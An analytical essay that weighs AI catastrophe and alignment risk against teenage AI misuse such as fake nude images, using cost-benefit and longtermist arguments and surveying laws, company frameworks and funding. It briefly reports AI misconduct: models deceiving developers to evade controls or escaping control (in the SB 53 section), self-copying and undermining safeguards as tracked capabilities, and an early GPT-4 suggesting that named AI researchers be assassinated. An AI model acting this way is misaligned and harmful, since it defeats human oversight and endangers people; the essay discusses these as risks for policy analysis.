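Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that the American government should spend far more on preventing nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, even if it cares only about people alive today. They count an event as a global catastrophe if it kills at least 5 billion people. For the next hundred years they use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

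1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) = 17%

or about 1.85% per decade if the risk stays constant. An American then has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

Shulman and Thornley propose a package of measures that would cost less than $400 billion over the decade. It includes prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, nuclear treaties and AI safety research. They assume the package would lower the chance of a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, for example from 1.85% to 1.75%.

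| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| American lives saved on average | 330 million × 0.055% | 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million per life | 181,500 × $7 million | $1.27 trillion |
| Value today, if the benefit comes in ten years | $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ | $646 billion |

The $7 million is a "value of a statistical life", which economists derive from how much people will pay to slightly reduce their risk of death, or how much extra pay they demand to accept a slightly higher risk. It is the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, and the 7% discount rate is the highest that American regulators use. With the department's main figure of $11.8 million, a 3% discount rate and a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, the benefit is about $8 trillion, or twenty times the cost.

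The weakest input is the assumed 0.1 percentage point reduction in risk. To defend it, Shulman and Thornley imagine a huge number of worlds like ours and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. That may be true, but it is a judgement not based on data. On their cautious figures, the package would not pay for itself if it lowered the risk by less than about 0.06 percentage points.

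They also value the benefit at $100,000 per healthy life-year and get about $412 billion, barely more than the cost. The package then costs about $97,000 per life-year, close to the $105,000 estimated earlier for school lessons about fake nudes. The package estimate counts only Americans. If people elsewhere have as many years to lose, counting everyone lowers the cost to about $3,600 per life-year.

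AI safety and governance would take at most $10 billion of the budget. At $7 million per life and a 7% discount rate, that sum is worth spending if it lowers the chance of human extinction within the decade by about 0.00085 percentage points. The median sceptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12%, or about 0.016% per decade if spread evenly. That sceptic should therefore support the spending if it removes about a twentieth of the decade's risk.

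### Jones's estimate for AI alone

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) asks how much of its income a country should spend each year on AI risk. He starts from the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output in response to a disease with a death rate of about 0.3%. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the average American produces in a year.

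His model has a single moment of danger in ten years, with a 1% chance of extinction if nobody acts. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's output would remove half of the removable part. If future generations are given no value, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for a decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%.

Most of the inputs are guesses, so Jones varied them in 10 million simulations. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output a year. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%.

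The zeros follow from a simple rule. Removing all of the removable risk is worth about 0.6 of a year's output per person:

1% × 0.5 × 120 years of consumption = 0.6

Multiplying this by the share of the removable risk that a year's output would remove (0.5) and by the ten years of spending gives 3 in the main case. If the result is below 1, even the first dollar is wasted. With a risk of 0.1% instead of 1%, the result is 0.3, so the best policy is to spend nothing. The median sceptic's 0.12% gives 0.36, even if all of the risk falls in the next ten years.

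On Jones's main assumptions, the median sceptic should spend nothing, while the previous calculation might justify spending $10 billion. The difference comes mostly from assumptions about how much spending would reduce the risk. Jones's assumptions imply that $400 billion would remove about 0.5% of the risk, whereas Shulman and Thornley assume that their package would remove at least 5% of it, and neither figure is based on measurement.

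Some of Jones's budget would also go towards preventing misuse. According to Gilson (2026), Jones's two worst cases are an AI-engineered virus in the wrong hands and a superintelligent AI that wipes people out, perhaps without malice.

Growiec and Prettner reach an even higher figure in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). They find that society should be willing to give up 70% or more of its yearly consumption to cut an immediate 10% risk of extinction to zero. This is the most that eliminating the risk could be worth, and it assumes that there is a way to eliminate it.

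### The break-even probability

These studies compare AI risk with money. To compare it with teenage misuse, we can calculate the break-even probability, the yearly chance of catastrophe at which its expected harm equals that of an everyday harm. Losing everyone alive would cost about

8 billion × 40 = 3.2 × 10¹¹ healthy life-years

The 40 is lower than the 50 years used earlier for individual deaths because it includes old people. The round estimate for fake sexual images in eleven countries was 60,000 life-years a year, so the break-even probability is

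60,000 ÷ (3.2 × 10¹¹) = 1.9 × 10⁻⁷

or about one in 5 million a year. The median sceptic's 0.12% by 2100 is about 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ a year, some 80 times higher. On this measure, even a typical sceptic should rank the alignment problem above fake nudes.

| What counts as teenage misuse | Life-years lost per year | Break-even probability per year | Median sceptic's estimate | Median worried participant's estimate |
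|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake sexual images in eleven countries | 60,000 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 80 times higher | 14,000 times higher |
| Fake sexual images worldwide | 560,000 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 9 times higher | 1,500 times higher |
| The same, plus the higher estimate for bioterrorism with AI | 3.1 million | 9.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.6 times higher | 270 times higher |
| A hundred times the eleven-country figure | 6 million | 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ | slightly lower | 140 times higher |

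The bioterrorism figure is the average of 50,000 added deaths a year derived from Righetti's estimates. Counting all of these deaths overstates the harm from teenage misuse, because the most likely attackers in his model are trained biologists.

If all teenage misuse weighed a hundred times as much as the eleven-country figure, the sceptic's ranking would reverse, but only narrowly. It would not reverse if each death counted as 50 lost years instead of 40. A hundredfold multiple is also high. The worldwide guess for fake images is only about nine times the eleven-country figure, so bullying, fraud, break-ins and all other misuse would have to add roughly ten times the harm of the images.

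Fake nudes remain the larger problem only under the most sceptical estimate, 0.0001% by 2100, which is about a fourteenth of the break-even probability even when only the eleven countries are counted.

### What a billion dollars would remove

The break-even calculation compares only the sizes of the two problems. A donor also needs to know what share of each problem their money would remove.

Suppose a donor spends $1 billion over ten years. Fake sexual images would cause the loss of about 5.6 million life-years worldwide in that time, so a programme that prevented a tenth of that loss would save 560,000. That might be possible if a few companies blocked nudify apps everywhere. If the donor paid for school lessons instead, at $105,000 per life-year, the money would save only about 9,500.

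Greaves and MacAskill (2021) estimate in *The case for strong longtermism* that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would avoid at least 1% of AI catastrophes. They concede there is no hard quantitative evidence for such estimates. The table applies their 1% figure, and the smaller shares implied by the two budgets above, to the risk in the next decade.

| Share of AI risk that $1 billion removes | Life-years saved, median sceptic | Life-years saved, median worried participant |
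|---|---|---|
| 1% (Greaves and MacAskill) | 500,000 | 83 million |
| 0.014% (Shulman and Thornley's package, on average) | 6,700 | 1.1 million |
| 0.0012% (Jones's main case) | 600 | 100,000 |

For the median sceptic, blocking the apps beats AI safety in every row, though only narrowly in the top one, and the school lessons beat AI safety in the two lower rows. For the worried participant, blocking the apps beats AI safety only in the bottom row, and AI safety beats the school lessons in every row.

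The bottom row probably undervalues the first billion. Donors usually fund the best projects first, but in Jones's formula the first billion achieves hardly more than the hundredth. The top row may be too optimistic because it describes the most promising work as it looked in 2021, and others have funded some of that work since.

People who argue about AI risk often skip this step. The forum post *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that urgent precautions are justified if there is even a 1% chance that people will build, within a decade, a technology that humanity might not survive. One commenter argued that safety work would be a poor investment even at 1%, because companies, universities and governments already take the risk seriously and nobody can study a dangerous AI that doesn't exist yet. The Anthropic experiment with automated researchers is some evidence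 against that last claim, but only for failures that also occur in today's models.

### Adding people who are not yet born

All of these calculations leave out future generations. Longtermists think improving the far future is a key moral priority because so many people may live in it. If they are right, the harm of extinction goes far beyond the deaths of everyone alive today.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a well-known version of the argument in 2013. If a billion people at a time live on Earth for another billion years, there will be about 10¹⁶ future lives. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth

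10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives

or a hundred million. Greaves and MacAskill use a main estimate of 10²⁴ future lives, which allows for settlement of other planets and for conscious computer programs. Their most restrictive estimate is 10¹⁴ lives, all on Earth. They assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, of which $1 billion would remove a hundredth. Even on the restrictive estimate, each $100 does as much good as saving 100 lives. Spent on malaria nets, $100 saves about 0.025 lives.

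Counting future generations makes extinction the larger expected harm even at the sceptics' low probabilities. If 10¹⁴ people would each live for 70 years, extinction would eliminate 7 × 10¹⁵ life-years. With 6 million life-years lost to teenage misuse each year, the break-even probability falls to about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰. The sceptics' lowest estimate is about fifteen times higher.

The result depends on two moral assumptions. The first is that it is bad if happy people never come to exist. Many people disagree, because someone who never exists has lost nothing. Greaves and MacAskill reply that an AI that took over might create a huge population of its own, perhaps of conscious machines, rather than end civilisation. How well those lives go matters even to people who see no loss in an empty universe.

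The other assumption is that a year of life counts the same whenever somebody lives it. Greaves and MacAskill admit that their argument fails with even a modest discount on future welfare. With a discount of 1% a year, eight billion people living on Earth forever count for only 100 years of today's population, or 8 × 10¹¹ life-years. That is two and a half times the life-years lost if everyone alive today died, so the future adds little to the earlier calculation. Most moral philosophers reject such a discount, because suffering is just as real if it happens later.

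Shulman and Thornley don't want governments to use the longtermist argument. Taken literally, it would justify cutting pensions and medical care for a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction, and voters would not accept that. They also think ordinary cost-benefit analysis would achieve almost as much, because it already justifies the best measures and each further measure achieves less. They make an exception for measures such as bunkers from which survivors could rebuild civilisation, because these do little for people alive now. If Americans were willing to pay $5 a year each for the sake of future generations, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on such measures.

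### When high risk makes prevention less valuable

David Thorstad, who gave the lowest estimate of AI risk among Carlsmith's reviewers, argues against longtermism without rejecting its premise that future people count equally. *High risk, low reward* accepts that premise and still concludes that reducing existential risk may not have astronomical value.

Suppose that each century humanity survives is worth the same amount, v, and that each carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is

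v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) ÷ r

The future is worth only four centuries if the risk r is 20% per century, and nearly a thousand if it is 0.1%. Yet removing a fraction f of this century's risk adds f × v, where v is the value of one century, whatever r is. This is because a higher risk makes it more urgent to survive this century but shortens the future that survival would secure, and the two effects cancel exactly.

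*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) argues that the reduction in risk Bostrom treats as tiny is actually enormous. Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future lives requires humanity to survive for ten million centuries, not just this one. Even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long requires an existential risk of less than two in a million per century, whereas many longtermists estimate this century's risk at 15% to 20%.

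Thorstad also recalculated a well-known estimate for biological risk, in which $250 billion lowers that risk by 1%. One version of the original model gave a cost of $18 to $50 per life-year. After he added a 20% risk per century from all causes and corrected for the difference between one century's risk and the total, the cost rose to between $35,000 and $100,000. The upper figure is close to the cost of the school lessons. With a background risk of 1%, the cost would be $1,800 to $5,000, so in this model spending on biological risk is less cost-effective when the background risk is higher.

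This is a strong objection to astronomical numbers, but teenage misuse still ranks lower without them. A century with eight billion people contains 8 × 10¹¹ life-years, so removing 1% of this century's total risk is worth 8 billion life-years. By the worldwide guess, a century of fake sexual images loses 56 million. The gap closes only if the money removes far less than 1% of the risk, or if AI makes up a very small part of the total.

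Longtermists can also reply that the risk won't stay constant. If it is high now but soon falls to almost nothing, surviving the dangerous period secures a very long future. In Thorstad's example, the risk is 20% per century during that period, and an intervention cuts it by a tenth for one century. That reduction is worth 16 centuries of human life if the period lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.1% per century, but less than half a century if the period lasts twenty centuries.

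Thorstad sees little evidence for such a fall. He doubts that humanity will become wise enough to bring it about, or that growing wealth will reliably buy safety. But he leaves aside the argument that advanced AI could itself end the dangerous period by managing the other risks. Of the arguments for a fall, this one matters most for the alignment problem, because only an AI with the right goals could be trusted to manage those risks.

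### Tiny probabilities and unknown effects

When the possible gain is large enough, even a tiny chance of it can determine the result of an expected-value calculation. The forum post *strong longtermism is simply correct* endorses this. A one-in-10¹⁶ chance that the future holds 10⁵⁶ people adds 10⁴⁰ to the expected number, so its anonymous defender sees little point in debating the size of the future. Critics call this fanaticism and object that, by the same reasoning, a donor should give everything to a stranger who promises a large enough miracle. The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson has defended fanaticism because theories that avoid it have strange consequences of their own.

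Under one such theory, people should ignore any chance below, say, one in a million. Greaves and MacAskill's $1 billion lowers the risk of catastrophe by one in 100,000, so a government would have to count it. A person who gives $100 to the same work lowers the risk by one in a trillion and could ignore it. Under this theory, ten million such donors would each be right to give nothing, although together they could pay for a programme that a government should fund. The school lessons avoid this problem because $100 pays for lessons for ten pupils and has perhaps a 1% chance of sparing one of them.

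This objection applies mainly to arguments about vast futures. The annual probabilities in the break-even calculation are small but not absurdly small, and people insure their houses against risks of a similar size.

Another worry is that nobody knows the long-run effects of what we do today. Greaves and MacAskill imagine that people in the Middle Ages who wanted to help the distant future might have spread Christianity by force and never thought of supporting science. Safety work can also backfire. Ord thinks it would be a mistake to develop ways to deflect asteroids, because somebody could use them to steer one towards Earth. A similar worry is that better alignment methods also help people who misuse AI.

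Greaves and MacAskill answer that AI safety research is still more likely to make AI safer than more dangerous. If they are right, this uncertainty makes the expected benefit smaller but still positive. Suppose a programme has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by 1% and a 40% chance of raising it by 1%. On average it lowers the risk by 0.2%, a fifth of what it would achieve if it were certain to help. At even odds, the average effect would be zero. Lessons about fake nudes also have unknown long-run effects, but the case for them rests mostly on effects that a school could observe within a few years.

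### Why the best-looking option tends to disappoint

If a donor compares uncertain estimates of many projects' value and picks the highest, that estimate is probably too high. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. It happens even if every estimate is unbiased, because picking the highest favors projects whose value was overestimated as well as projects that are good.

Suppose ten programmes against teenage misuse and ten against AI catastrophe would each save 1,000 life-years at the same cost. Estimates for the misuse programmes are equally likely to be double or half the true figure. Estimates for the AI programmes are equally likely to be a hundred times too high or a hundred times too low. There is a 99.9% chance that at least one AI programme appears to save 100,000 life-years and ranks first, although it is no better than the others.

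A sensible donor would therefore adjust uncertain estimates towards what similar programmes usually achieve, with the largest adjustments for the least certain. This counts against AI safety, where estimates of what $1 billion would achieve differ by a factor of 800. But AI safety could still be a good choice, because even after a large adjustment, the worried participant's 83 million life-years would remain well above the 560,000 from blocking the apps.

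### Whether many small harms can outweigh a death

The calculations so far add up harms without limit. At the weight for mild anxiety, 16,000 people who are anxious for a month together lose as much as one person who dies 40 years early. But many people think that no number of anxious months could justify letting somebody die.

The philosopher Alex Voorhoeve defends a compromise called limited aggregation. Harms of similar seriousness add up, so it is better to save a thousand people from losing a leg than one person from dying. But harms that are trivial compared with the worst one at stake do not count against it at all. Defenders of the view disagree about how minor a harm must be, relative to the worst one, to be ignored.

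Applied to outcomes, this view favours the alignment problem, because extinction kills people and most fake nudes don't lead to a death. But the effect may be small. In the mixed estimate for fake images, three-quarters of the loss comes from the 5% of victims who have severe anxiety for two years. If their suffering is serious enough to count against a death, the estimated burden of fake images falls by only a quarter. If it isn't, the only misuse harms that still count are suicides, whose number is unknown.

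The same view can support ranking teenage misuse first when it is applied to each person's own prospects. On the median sceptic's estimate, an average person loses about five and a half hours of expected life a year to AI risk. The average victim of fake images loses 26 days. If a few hours are trivial next to 26 days, the small risks to eight billion people do not add up to a reason to neglect the victims. On the worried participant's estimate, each person loses 38 days a year, which is clearly not trivial, so everybody's risk counts and the alignment problem ranks far above teenage misuse.

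But it is unclear why we should measure the harm to victims by what happened to them and the harm to everyone else by their risk, since nobody knows who next year's victims will be. If about 1% of teenagers worldwide are targeted each year, an average teenager loses about six hours a year to fake images, almost the same as the sceptic's figure for AI risk. Thorstad lists limits on aggregation among the ways to resist longtermism, but in this comparison they can support either side.

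### Rankings by assumption

The table shows which problem ranks first for three participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment. It uses the worldwide figure for fake sexual images to represent teenage misuse unless a row gives another figure.

| Assumption | Lowest sceptic (0.0001% by 2100) | Median sceptic (0.12%) | Median worried participant (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm to people alive today | Teenage misuse | Alignment problem | Alignment problem |
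| The same, with teenage misuse at 6 million life-years a year | Teenage misuse | Nearly equal | Alignment problem |
| $1 billion removes 10% of the misuse or 1% of the AI risk | Teenage misuse | Nearly equal | Alignment problem |
| $1 billion removes 10% of the misuse or 0.0012% of the AI risk | Teenage misuse | Teenage misuse | Teenage misuse |
| 10¹⁴ future people count equally | Alignment problem | Alignment problem | Alignment problem |
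| Future people count, at a discount of 1% a year | Teenage misuse | Alignment problem | Alignment problem |
| Future people count, the total risk is the same every century, and money removes 1% of the AI risk | Depends on the other risks | Alignment problem | Alignment problem |
| A donor of $100 ignores chances below one in a million | Teenage misuse | Teenage misuse | Teenage misuse |
| No number of non-fatal harms outweighs a death | Depends on the number of suicides | Alignment problem | Alignment problem |
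| Actual victims' losses against each person's own risk, with trivial losses ignored | Teenage misuse | Teenage misuse | Alignment problem |

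## How laws, companies and campaigners divide attention

Legislators and AI companies must decide which harms to guard against before forecasters agree, and their rules for the most advanced AI amount to a ranking. Most of these rules apply only to harm of a certain size or kind, so they cover much of what people fear from misaligned AI but almost no teenage misuse.

### Where the thresholds lie

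California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish how they assess and reduce "catastrophic risk". The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of a database of AI laws, defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

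- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human supervision
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

The threshold of 50 people was the result of bargaining. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes an earlier draft that set it at 100. New York's RAISE Act also started at 100, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The amended bill published by the New York State Senate uses almost the same wording as California's test. Neither state counts a fall in share value as property damage. The *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027.

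The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that companies can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. It lists four "systemic" risks that developers of the most advanced models must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. As CSET notes, developers must also look for other risks. Examples they should consider include child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. But a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The EU sets no threshold in deaths or dollars.

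Companies set their thresholds higher. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, used nearly the same figures to illustrate a catastrophe. Later versions tie safeguards mainly to what a model can do, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

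| Rule | People | Money | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | more than 50 killed or seriously injured | more than $1 billion of property damage | a single incident, and one of three kinds of conduct |
| RAISE Act (New York, as amended) | the same | the same | the same |
| EU code | no number | no number | specific to the most advanced capabilities, significant for the EU market, able to spread at scale |
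| OpenAI (2025) | thousands killed or gravely injured | hundreds of billions of dollars | plausible, measurable, new, and immediate or irreversible |
| Anthropic (2023) | thousands killed, as an example | hundreds of billions of dollars, as an example | directly caused by an AI model, and impossible without it |

These thresholds treat money and lives more consistently than the Delphi survey's scale did. California's figures imply $20 million per death, about twice what American regulators would normally pay to prevent one. If OpenAI's "thousands" means 2,000 people and its "hundreds of billions" means $200 billion, its figures imply $100 million per death.

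Under its risk framework, OpenAI tracks a danger only if it meets all five criteria, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The severity criterion excludes teenage misuse, and the requirement that a danger be measurable makes it harder for the alignment problem to qualify. In 2025 OpenAI put several capabilities that would matter in an AI takeover, such as a model's ability to copy itself or undermine safeguards, in a lower category for further research.

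In May, OpenAI (2026) called its framework the foundation of its approach when it explained how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a new version of the framework was on its way.

### Harms that never add up

Fake sexual images stay below California's threshold for a catastrophe however many victims there are. Each case is a separate incident, few cause a death or physical injury, and none involves a weapon or an AI system acting on its own. The mixed estimate of the harm in eleven countries was 84,000 healthy life-years lost a year. That is about 33 times the loss from an incident that killed 51 people, which could count as a catastrophe and would amount to about 2,550 life-years at 50 per death.

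The definition also depends on whether a person supervised the AI. A cyberattack that did $2 billion of damage would count if an AI agent carried it out on its own, but not if a teenager directed a chatbot through it.

SB 53 has a lower threshold for reporting incidents. A developer must tell the state if it loses control of a model and anyone is hurt. It must also report when a model deceives it to get around its controls, if the deception clearly raises the risk of catastrophe and happened outside a test designed to provoke it. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody and did no known damage near $1 billion, so only the rule on deception might have covered it.

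SB 53's definition covers only "material" risks, a word the law doesn't define, so even extinction could fall outside it if it is unlikely enough. The median sceptic's forecast in the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment implies about 125,000 expected deaths a year from AI, but the yearly chance of a catastrophe is only 1.6 in 100,000, which a company's lawyers could call immaterial.

There are good reasons for a threshold. People can correct their rules after small harms, but perhaps not after a very large one. Fifty deaths in one day can overwhelm a hospital that could cope with fifty spread over a year. The developers covered by SB 53 are also mostly the wrong target for a law on nudify apps, because other companies make those apps, probably with much smaller models.

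A harm excluded from one law may come under another. Most state AI laws deal with matters such as bias and discrimination, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*. Two weeks after SB 53, California enacted SB 243, which requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and sets no minimum number of victims. Congress and the EU have passed separate laws on sexual images.

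That defence works only if the other rules are adequate, which is doubtful for persuasion. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would instead restrict political campaigning and lobbying in its terms of service and watch for violations. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi found the reasoning unconvincing. The framework's first version described its highest level for persuasion as a model that could get almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. The post also quotes an assessment generated by OpenAI's model o3, which included a recommendation to restore persuasion at least as a subject for research.

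European campaigners made a broader objection while the EU was drafting its code. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group, complained that the first draft's list of risks favoured "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" over harms with evidence behind them (CDT, 2024). The third draft moved child abuse material and intimate images into an appendix of optional considerations. Child-safety and human-rights groups replied in a joint letter, *Civil society's urgent warning* (CDT, 2025), that the AI Act lets a risk count as systemic because of its reach alone, so lawmakers had not asked for a severity test as well.

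They partly succeeded, because the final code requires developers to consider these harms when they look for systemic risks. But the condition about advanced capabilities still lets developers easily set them aside. A crude app can undress a photo, so a more capable model adds little harm. This reasoning is sensible if the aim is to count marginal harm from the best models, but it doesn't justify neglecting the harm if the same developers also run image generators that millions of people use.

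### One request from a thousand users

Anthropic uses a method without a threshold for most everyday requests. Its constitution for Claude, a document that sets out how the model should behave, tells the model to imagine the same message coming from many different people, say a thousand users, and to choose the reply that would work best as a policy for all of them. In numbers:

value of answering = (honest users × benefit to each) − (malicious users × harm that the answer adds for each)

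Suppose a thousand people each ask Claude for forty short messages about a school, each message in a different teenager's voice. In this invented example, 950 are teachers or writers, who each gain the equivalent of 0.01 healthy days. The other 50 are bullies, whose victims each lose two healthy days, one of those days because of the AI. The benefit is 9.5 days and the added harm is 50, so Claude should refuse or ask what the messages are for. If the bullies would have written nearly all the messages themselves, and AI adds only 5% of the harm, the added harm is 5 days and Claude should help.

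The same formula can handle a catastrophe. If one user in a million wants to start an epidemic that would kill 2.5 million people, and the answer makes success one percentage point more likely, each answer causes on average

0.000001 × 0.01 × 2,500,000 = 0.025 deaths

or 25 deaths per thousand users. Hardly any convenience for honest users could justify that. The constitution accordingly says that some requests are too dangerous even if only one person in a million would misuse the answer.

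Anthropic does not rely on this calculation in every case. Its constitution also lists a few things Claude must never do, whatever the apparent benefit. Most of them concern mass death or seizing power, but one is making child sexual abuse material. Making a fake sexual image of one fourteen-year-old is therefore as strictly forbidden as helping with a biological weapon, although only the second meets California's threshold.

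The thousand-user test mainly helps with misuse. It depends on guesses about who is asking, and it can't work if the model doesn't follow its constitution.

### Money and staff

The alignment problem ranks first under the thresholds, but staffing appears to follow a different order. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety, roughly 600 of them on technical work. Alignment research is only part of that work. At a Senate hearing on child safety in January 2024, Mark Zuckerberg said that around 40,000 people worked on safety and security at Meta, and TikTok's chief executive gave the same figure for his company.

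Those 80,000 people also deal with fraud, terrorism, spam and other problems, and nobody has published how many of them protect children from AI misuse. If 2% did, that would be 1,600 people, close to McAleese's count. The platform figures are also more than two years old, and they include many moderators who review posts, whose hours are hard to compare with hours of research.

Spending figures have similar gaps. In early 2025, Open Philanthropy planned to spend about $40 million on technical AI safety research over five months, and the British government's AI Security Institute began a £15 million alignment programme that July. TikTok expected to spend more than $2 billion on trust and safety in 2024. The American government spends roughly $100 million a year on its programme for missing and exploited children, which also pays for police work unrelated to AI.

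AI companies may spend more on internal safety work than all the grants for alignment research combined, but they rarely publish the figures. OpenAI's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%, according to Constantin. On only $1 billion of computing a year, that would cost $200 million. Monitoring isn't alignment research, but it reduces some of the same risk.

Alignment research is probably more neglected relative to its expected harm, at least for anyone who accepts the median sceptic's estimate. By that estimate, the expected loss from misaligned AI is about nine times the worldwide loss from fake sexual images, so even if equal numbers of people worked on each problem, alignment would have far fewer people per life-year lost. But very little child-safety money is likely to go towards stopping nudify apps, so a small donor could find neglected work on either problem.

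### The charge of distraction

Some critics think talk of extinction takes attention away from people AI already harms. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher who studies harm to marginalised groups, wrote a reply with Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. They argued that the letter focused on hypothetical risks and ignored present harms, including the exploitation of workers and a flood of synthetic media. They blamed companies' decisions rather than an imagined powerful machine.

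In an editorial that June, *Nature* similarly urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". It suggested that the image of an all-powerful machine attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this charge in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (*PNAS*, 2025). They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits, and then rated how worried they were about various risks. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Throughout, participants were much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

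This is good evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that the public can only worry about one thing at a time. It is much weaker evidence about legislators and funders. Participants only read a few headlines, which is different from years of lobbying. They could also worry more about one risk without worrying less about another, whereas a parliamentary committee with time for one bill has to choose between risks.

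The legislative record is mixed. The third draft of the EU's code supports the critics, since it treated loss of control as a compulsory category of risk and child abuse material as an optional one. But California passed SB 53, its law on catastrophic risk, and a law on companion chatbots within two weeks of each other. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are evidence against the claim that talk of catastrophe weakens regulation, because legislators justified both with catastrophic risk. The critics could answer that these laws mostly require companies to publish documents. The RAISE Act caps fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and victims can't sue under it.

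The philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that *Nature* broke a basic rule of safety, which is that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. People who want to dismiss the danger therefore carry a heavier burden of proof than those who want to investigate it. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals. Managers said they aimed for a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, while engineers put the real rate at about 1 in 100.

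He suggests commercial aviation as a rough standard for AI, with about one serious accident in 10 million flights. Nobody knows what in AI would correspond to one flight, but if it were one year of development, the median sceptic's estimate of the risk would be about 160 times the aviation rate.

Price's rule resembles an expected-harm calculation, and it is a convincing argument against ignoring the risk altogether. But a government can't use it to decide how much to spend. Present harms could still get too little money, as the editorial claims, even if it is wrong to call warnings fearmongering. Price accepts that resources are limited, and he wants the same community to work on both kinds of risk, partly to avoid wasteful specialisation.

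### Work that helps with both problems

Present harms may make later ones more likely, which is one reason not to rank the problems. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, use Toby Ord's term "existential risk factor" for something that makes the destruction of humanity more likely without directly causing it. War between great powers is the usual example. They argue that today's AI can have this effect if it damages trust in information or shifts power between states, companies and citizens. A society that can't agree on what is true may respond badly to a pandemic or an out-of-control AI system.

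They offer this as a hypothesis and don't estimate its size. If present misuse raised the risk of an AI catastrophe by 1% of its current level, it would add about 50,000 lost life-years a year on the median sceptic's estimate and about 8.3 million on the median worried participant's. The first figure is small compared with the 560,000 lost directly to fake sexual images, and the second is about fifteen times as large. Someone who is very worried about AI could therefore have a strong reason to fight misuse for its indirect effects alone. But the argument fits political disinformation much better than fake nudes, because it is hard to see how cruelty at one school would make a world war more likely.

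Small-scale misuse can also be a warning. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* discusses the idea that a developer would probably notice small-scale misuse before large-scale misuse happened. This is plausible for fraud and ordinary hacking, which many people attempt, but much less plausible for an engineered virus, because the first successful attempt could be the disaster.

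Some alignment work reduces both risks directly. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) point out in *Safeguarding the safeguards* that a model which acts as its developer intended is less likely to pursue goals nobody wants and more likely to refuse requests the developer has forbidden. They contrast this with an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained to be helpful but not yet to be harmless. When a tester posed as an anti-AI radical, the model suggested assassinating leading AI researchers and named them.

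They advise governments and charities to fund the alignment work that reduces risk the most relative to how much it improves the product. Companies already have good reason to pay for anything that makes a chatbot more useful, so public money spent on that may only replace theirs.

Guest and colleagues also describe a "dangerous valley", in which a partial improvement does harm. Suppose a company would gain $5 billion by releasing a model and lose $20 billion if the model caused a catastrophe that cost society $1 trillion. The company would release the model if the chance of catastrophe were below 25%. If research lowered that chance from 30% to 10%, the company would release it, and society's expected loss would rise from zero to $100 billion. Funders can reduce this danger by also supporting regulators who can block a release.

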